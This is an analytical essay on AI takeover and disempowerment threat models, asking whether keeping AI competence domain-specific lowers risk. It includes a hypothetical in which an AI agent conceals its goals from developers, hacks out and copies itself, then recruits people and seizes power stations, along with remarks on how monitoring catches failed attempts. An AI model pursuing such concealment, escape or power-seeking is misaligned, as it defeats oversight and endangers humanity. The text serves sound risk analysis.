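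Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow the story. They compare the situation to a game against a strong chess program, where a spectator can't predict the moves but can predict the winner. A flaw in one of Sable's steps therefore doesn't refute their conclusion. The analogy is weak, however, because we know the chess program will win from its countless wins under the same rules, and no AI has a record of winning against humanity. Their conclusion would be doubtful if the skills that matter in such a conflict were like long-range weather forecasting, where much greater intelligence brings little advantage. Nobody has shown that they are, and people have gained power over others often enough to suggest that skill makes a difference.

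Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* assumes less than either book. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

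"Some set" means that a system could qualify with only a few of these skills. It is mainly the third property that requires breadth. A system that modelled only proteins could be the best protein designer in the world without having any model of the developer who could switch it off. Carlsmith's argument therefore requires broad understanding but outstanding ability in only a few fields. It doesn't require a single agent, because he considers the combined power that misaligned systems gain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise argues that people could lose control of AI even if it didn't surpass them in every cognitive domain.

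Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps hold, so we can see how much an argument against feasibility would matter.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
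| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. (Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.) With the other five numbers unchanged, the product would fall below 0.1% only if the chance of building such systems were less than about 1.3%. The no-free-lunch theorems provide no reason for a figure that low, because these systems don't need to be good at everything.

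### What would removing generality achieve?

Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, breaks AGI down into autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI is most dangerous when a system has all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. He wants people to stop short of that point and build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. He describes AGI as matching or exceeding humans at nearly all tasks, so he doesn't claim that it would be universal.

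*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, gives examples of systems with only one of these properties. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak and dependent on its user. AlphaGo is highly capable, but only at Go. Aguirre considers these the least worrying kinds of AI and expects systems with two of the properties to need much more careful management.

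Removing generality has two main benefits on this view. A narrow system lacks the knowledge to find harmful routes to its goal, such as theft in Byrnes's example of the solar-cell inventor. It also can't replace people wholesale, so they keep the knowledge and positions they need to stay in charge. Aguirre demands a guarantee for any autonomous system that states how likely it is to exceed its limits and justifies that figure. A narrower scope should make this guarantee easier to provide.

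But Aguirre also wants to combine narrow components into larger systems that are both highly general and highly capable. The safety of such a system would depend on human control over its important decisions, not on a lack of breadth. A company could create the dangerous combination of autonomy, generality and capability by removing the people who approve each step, and would have a reason to if they slowed the system down. To prevent this, Aguirre proposes legal limits on computing power and strict liability for developers whose systems combine all three properties. His framework explains why a specialist is less likely to take over, but it doesn't show that a society full of specialists would avoid building systems with all three properties.

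He also writes that people have no meaningful way to control a superhuman AI with all three properties. The three-part definition doesn't establish this. That would require a separate argument that every method of control fails.

### Removing one skill at a time

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that few warnings describe, step by step, how AI could get from its current abilities to a catastrophe. A simple scenario shows which skills an AI would need to do this. An AI agent inside a company wants to keep its present goals. It hides this from its developers, breaks into their systems and copies itself to outside servers. It steals money and hires people through a front company. They help it develop a weapon that governments can't defend against, and it uses the threat of this weapon to take control of power stations and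 chip factories. Eventually robots run the power stations and factories, and the agent no longer needs people.

An agent that can't persuade people can still recruit them. Many people will do ordinary work for a stranger who pays on time, and they don't need to know what the work is for. The ability to deceive is harder to replace. If the developers can tell whenever the agent is lying, they will probably stop it before it has any money to spend.

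Hacking skill is easy to replace after an agent escapes, but not before. An agent with money could pay criminals to break into a computer, but it has no money until it escapes. To escape without hacking, it would need an insider to copy it, or developers who had already given it broad access to the internet and to company accounts. If the developers publish the model's weights, it doesn't need to escape.

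An agent that is bad at research can hire scientists, use specialised programs such as AlphaFold, or steal a weapon that already exists. All of these take time and involve more people. If each of 100 employees independently has a 1% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting the project, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The agent might not need a weapon if enough businesses and governments came to depend on its services, though this would give people longer to notice what was happening.

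Strategy is the hardest skill to replace. It involves choosing the plan, judging when to act, and noticing when a step is going wrong. An agent that lacks this skill can't ask a consultant how to take over the world. It could ask a hundred consultants about small parts of the problem, but fitting their answers together would take most of the skill it lacks. A group of people who wanted the takeover could supply the strategy, but the AI would then be their tool.

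The agent needs robotics only for the final step, killing everyone. Without capable robots, it can still rule through people who run the power stations for pay or out of fear, but it can't kill everyone without losing the workers who keep its computers running. A lack of robotics therefore changes the outcome from extinction to disempowerment, at least until the agent gets robots. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on distinguishing these outcomes. They argue that an account of extinction must explain why survival and recovery would fail everywhere, and that evidence that AI could cause a severe disaster doesn't show this.

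### When is one gap enough?

Sceptics are right that high average ability is not enough for a plan like this. Suppose the plan has five steps, all of which must succeed. A system with a 77% chance at each step completes the plan 27% of the time. A system with a 95% chance at four steps and a 5% chance at the fifth has the same average, but completes the plan only 4% of the time. General models in late 2026 have this kind of uneven ability, so their benchmark averages are weak evidence of whether they could carry out a takeover.

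A gap in an agent's abilities matters less if the agent can keep trying. If it has a 5% chance of succeeding at its weak step, 20 independent attempts raise its chance of succeeding at least once to 64%. But if each failed attempt has a 20% chance of exposing the agent and ending the plan, its chance of getting through the step never exceeds about 21%, however many attempts it makes. How well people monitor AI systems and respond to early failures can therefore matter as much as how capable the systems are.

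The agent might also choose a plan that avoids its weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but others may remain. An agent that can't do biology may look for a plan that needs only money and hacking. The most important gaps are therefore in skills that nearly every plan requires. In this scenario those skills are concealment and strategy, since money, people or tools could replace most of the others.

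Strategy is also hard to learn by practice, because the agent gets only one attempt at a takeover. It could study past coups and conquests, but none of those was an AI's attempt to overpower humanity. The lack of practice makes failure more likely but not certain, since people have often seized power without a rehearsal.

Current models tend to stick with their first attempt, which would probably ruin a long plan that met active resistance. But no theorem about learning implies that later models will share this weakness.

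## Which threat models survive if AI competence stays domain-specific?

An AI that is excellent in one field and poor in the rest could still do serious harm, even if it can't plan or conceal a takeover. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider AGI too vague a term to base policy on. They point out that a system that can't fold clothes or drive a car might not count as AGI but could still threaten national security. They want governments to watch three capabilities instead: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research.

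An AI skilled only at cyberattack or virology would still be dangerous, because a person who wants to do harm already has a goal and a plan, and needs AI only for the skill they lack. AI research is a special case, because a system that excelled at it could build systems for other fields, so AI competence would no longer stay domain-specific.

### Cyberattack and biology

The evidence on cyberattacks changed quickly during 2026. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), backed by more than 30 countries, assessed the risks of general-purpose AI. According to the technology news site TechInformed, it found that AI could help with several stages of an attack but couldn't reliably carry out a long one without people. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. A summary with the same title (Fattahi, 2026) mentions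 that AI agents had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. The two findings are compatible if competitions mostly set short, well-defined problems, while a real attack has many steps and no clear instructions.

By August the outlook was worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reported that scientists broadly expected cyberattack skills at the level of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to spread and cause disruption within months, partly through models that anyone can download. By then, general models had broken into the computers of real organisations during security tests. In November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rated the evidence for AI-enabled cyberattacks and fraud as strong.

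An AI that finds software flaws also helps defenders, who can fix them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that fixing flaws this way works for software with frequent updates, such as Chrome, but much less well for power grids and water systems. These can go years without a fix because they must keep running, or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. Attackers also need only one flaw. If a system has 300 flaws and its defenders have a 99% chance of fixing each, the chance that at least one remains is about 95%, although an attacker still has to find it.

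The evidence is less direct for biology. The Singapore Consensus reports that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse from their models, and that others are about to release similarly capable models for anyone to download. Failing to rule out a risk is weaker evidence than demonstrating one, but a realistic test of the worst case would be too dangerous to run. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites a warning from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, that AI is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse.

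The number of people with the necessary expertise matters because very few people want to cause a mass-casualty attack. Suppose one person in a million would do so if they could. Among 30,000 people with the necessary skills, the expected number of attackers is 0.03. If AI gave 30 million people the same ability, the expected number would be 30. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They fear that a similar group with AI could do much worse.

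Nearly all of this evidence comes from general models, so it only suggests what a specialised model could do. An exception is Fattahi's figure that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse, since those tools are built for biology alone. A specialised model would probably help different people than a general one would. A program that accepts and returns only molecular sequences is most useful to someone who already knows what to ask for and what to do with the answer. A general model can also explain its answer and help a beginner understand what went wrong. Keeping AI specialised would therefore offer some protection against novices but little against trained scientists. A chatbot that knew only biology would remove much of the protection against novices, because it could also explain its answers.

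### Persuasion

The best experimental evidence is on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, and four had been world champions. They helped choose the policies and had about eight hours of paid research time. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

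| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to a chat with an AI about a non-political topic. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group the human came from. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

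Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The experiments tested only general chatbots, including versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. If these persuade mainly by supplying many relevant facts, an AI specialized in persuasion that knew nothing about the topic would be much less effective. But a political campaign often needs to win only one argument, and a system that knew everything about one referendum might do just as well there. Such a system could affect an election without being able to plan a takeover. The experiments are weaker evidence about lasting influence, because participants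 gave their second rating straight after the conversation. They had also agreed to talk, whereas a voter can ignore the message.

### Narrow systems with the wrong objective

A narrow system can also do harm that nobody intends. Suppose a video recommender earns a point for every minute people watch. If false stories hold viewers for 11 minutes on average and accurate ones for 10, the recommender will learn to favour false stories, even with no concept of truth, knowledge of politics or plan.

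*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford) gives similar examples from real products. Companies use AI to make games more addictive and to choose messages that appeal to people, whether or not the messages are true. The developers of XiaoIce, a chatbot, trained it partly to keep conversations going for as long as possible.

A recommender can't hide what it is doing or copy itself to another server, so its owner can always switch it off. This makes the harm easier to reverse than a takeover. But companies and governments still have to decide to reverse it, even though the owner may be making money from the recommender and its users may enjoy it.

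Sometimes a narrow system acts too quickly for anyone to switch it off. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped make American share prices fall steeply within minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a "flash war", in which a small mistake by a military AI leads to retaliation before a human can intervene. A system that only classifies radar signals could make that mistake.

Drexler also imagines a system with internet access whose objective is to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet that a share price will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make it fall. The objective is narrow, but the plan requires knowledge of finance, journalism and electricity. A specialist in trading could learn by trial and error that certain posts move prices. It is much less likely to discover an attack on a power grid that way, because the attack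 takes many steps and earns nothing until the last one. The most extreme harms from a badly chosen objective therefore require competence in many domains, though the ordinary ones don't.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without any AI seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. Companies need them as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

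If AI does the work instead, this dependence weakens. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Employers who kept people on, or insisted on checking every AI decision, would lose business to those who didn't. Companies that profited from automation could use the money to influence politics and public opinion, making the process harder to stop. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain rich for a while through investments or government payments but have less and less say over what the economy is for. In a worse version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet their basic needs.

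This can happen without any single AI being broadly competent. Chin classifies it as a risk from the combined effect of many systems, whose competence can vary. One system might replace accountants while another replaces translators, and neither needs any information about the other.

For this threat model to hold, specialist AIs must together cover most human work. Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic and left people free to move to more complex jobs. If specialists could do 70 of 100 kinds of work and nothing could automate the other 30, people could move into those 30 and might even earn more there. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that if bottlenecks remain, the people with the scarce skills may capture most of the gains.

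Gaps in AI competence protect workers only until companies fill them. If a worker needs two years to retrain and a company needs six months to build a specialist AI for the new job, each new job will be automated before the worker is ready for it. Building the specialist may require records of people doing the job well, which would slow automation in new occupations but not in those with decades of records.

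Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but he thinks they neglect feedback in the other direction, such as people organising against AI. He adds that people respond to expectations as well as events. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money, and fear of AI could similarly cause upheaval before AI itself could.

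Resistance is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. It is less reassuring about the eventual outcome, because resistance can fail and Jedlička himself expects that AI could bring major social conflict. In reply to a similar objection, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who resist the pressure to automate will lose out to those who don't. This is true of a single company, but it applies less well to a law that covers every company in a country, although that country might still fall behind its rivals.

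### Does a group of specialists amount to a general agent?

Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a limited task, such as translating a text or designing an engine. One service would develop new ones. He calls this comprehensive AI services, and says that "comprehensive" is effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI. If he is right, the systems could together do anything a general agent could, even if each stayed within its own domain.

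Drexler denies that a collection of specialized AI services would have to behave like one agent. A customer can choose between competing services and ask a third to find faults in either one's plan. A translation program's only goal is to translate the text it is given, so it has no reason to seek money or computing power, however intelligent it is. Developers also have a financial reason to leave out skills that a task doesn't require. Drexler compares this to vehicle design, where no single vehicle can be as fast as a racing car and carry as many passengers as a bus.

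These points show that a group of specialists need not be a general agent, but people could still make it one. Drexler accepts that services could be combined into a unified agent, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge by accident. A collection becomes an agent when some part of it keeps a goal from one task to the next, chooses which services to use and acts on their answers. Suppose a company connects specialists in coding, advertising, purchasing and law to a scheduling program, and sets it to maximise this year's profits. Even if the program has no legal knowledge of its own, it can query the legal service for ways to avoid an inspection.

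The scheduler still has to make good use of the specialists, which may be hard. In the 2014 post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong writes that he usually pictures how a dangerous general AI could arise as specialists being networked together, but he questions whether this would work. He imagines AIs with social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each scored from 0 to 100, and multiplies the three scores to measure an AI's power.

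| Scores (social, spatial, scientific) | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |
| 21, 21, 5 (a social and a spatial specialist, badly combined) | 2,205 |
| 100, 100, 5 (the same two, perfectly combined) | 50,000 |

If the first three AIs take equal effort to build, the extreme specialist is the most powerful. Armstrong supposes that joining two specialists might produce only the fourth AI, which is weaker than either alone. With a perfect connection, the pair would be 20 times as powerful as one specialist. He invented the scores, so the example shows only that the pair's power depends heavily on the connection. He concludes that the most dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one field. One reply to the post compares an AI with great social skill and little else to a dictator who is brilliant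 at taking power but has no idea what to do with it.

Another reply is that predictors answering the same question can already be combined into a mixture that does almost as well as its best member. Armstrong answers that the difficulty lies in combining specialists in different fields. Someone planning an expedition like Columbus's must decide how much time to spend charming royalty, inspecting ships and testing the crew, and no specialist in just one of these tasks can say how to divide that time.

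By 2026, general language models were doing some of this work. GPT-6.2, for example, designed the shapes of proteins and relied on specialised programs for their sequences. This suggests that specialists are easier to connect than Armstrong feared, but only when a general model coordinates them. If all AI competence stayed within separate domains, no such model would exist, so people or simple software would have to coordinate the specialists, and people would keep much of the control.

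Coordinating specialists by hand takes a lot of labour. With 100 specialists, there are 4,950 pairs that might need to exchange information, and even a well-organised system may make thousands of exchanges a day. If a person took one minute to approve each of 10,000 daily exchanges, the work would require about 21 full-time reviewers. Automatic monitoring would take less labour. Drexler suggests monitoring which services a system calls on, so that a warning would be triggered if a food-production system called on a service for help with making poisons.

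Drexler also argues that competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to do so, because they think AI will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment and suppliers. Drexler is more convincing about decisions that a company makes ten times a year, since a day's delay does little harm. But if AI makes the thousands of smaller decisions in between, it may determine which options managers see.

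### What do domain limits buy?

Keeping AI specialised still has safety benefits. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system specialised if it offers outsiders only a few well-specified services, however complicated it is inside. Testers can check the system against a clear specification. El-Mhamdi and colleagues find it absurd that the European Union's AI Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones, and compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on eyes.

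Specialized systems are easier to test than general agents. If a system does one job with 1,000 kinds of input, its developers can test every kind. If an agent takes ten actions in a row, each chosen from 1,000 options, there are 10^30 possible sequences, and developers can test only a tiny fraction of them. Developers can also limit what a specialist knows, because a system can't always infer knowledge it wasn't given. Drexler observes that nobody who knew physics but no language could work out the contents of a Wikipedia article.

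Separate systems also limit how far a failure spreads. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's online email service. Microsoft's cloud services are so closely connected that a break-in can endanger customers who use only a few of them. Specialised systems contain a failure only if their owners keep them apart.

A specialist also has fewer ways to take control. According to a reply to Armstrong's post, a narrow intelligence can try only one approach, while a general one can search through many. Suppose there are ten independent routes to power, each with a 5% chance of success. An agent that can try all ten has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 5% for an agent that knows only one route. If the more general agent can first judge which route is most promising, it may not need to risk the others.

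These benefits most weaken the threat of takeover by a single agent, because takeover requires concealment, strategy and a broad understanding of the agent's situation at the same time. They also weaken the threat of an agent seizing control of its own reward, since a pure specialist would probably never generate such a plan. Both threats remain if companies connect specialists to a capable coordinator, or if Armstrong is right that a bare minimum of general intelligence could be enough.

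Misuse by skilled people is almost unaffected. A specialist system can cause harm in only one way, but an attacker can choose the system that suits the attack. A clearly specified objective can still cause harm if it is a bad one, such as "minutes watched" for a recommender. Narrowness does make such a system easier to correct once people decide to. Gradual disempowerment depends on how many domains AI enters, so a thousand specialist systems would be as serious a threat as one general system if they replaced people in the same jobs.
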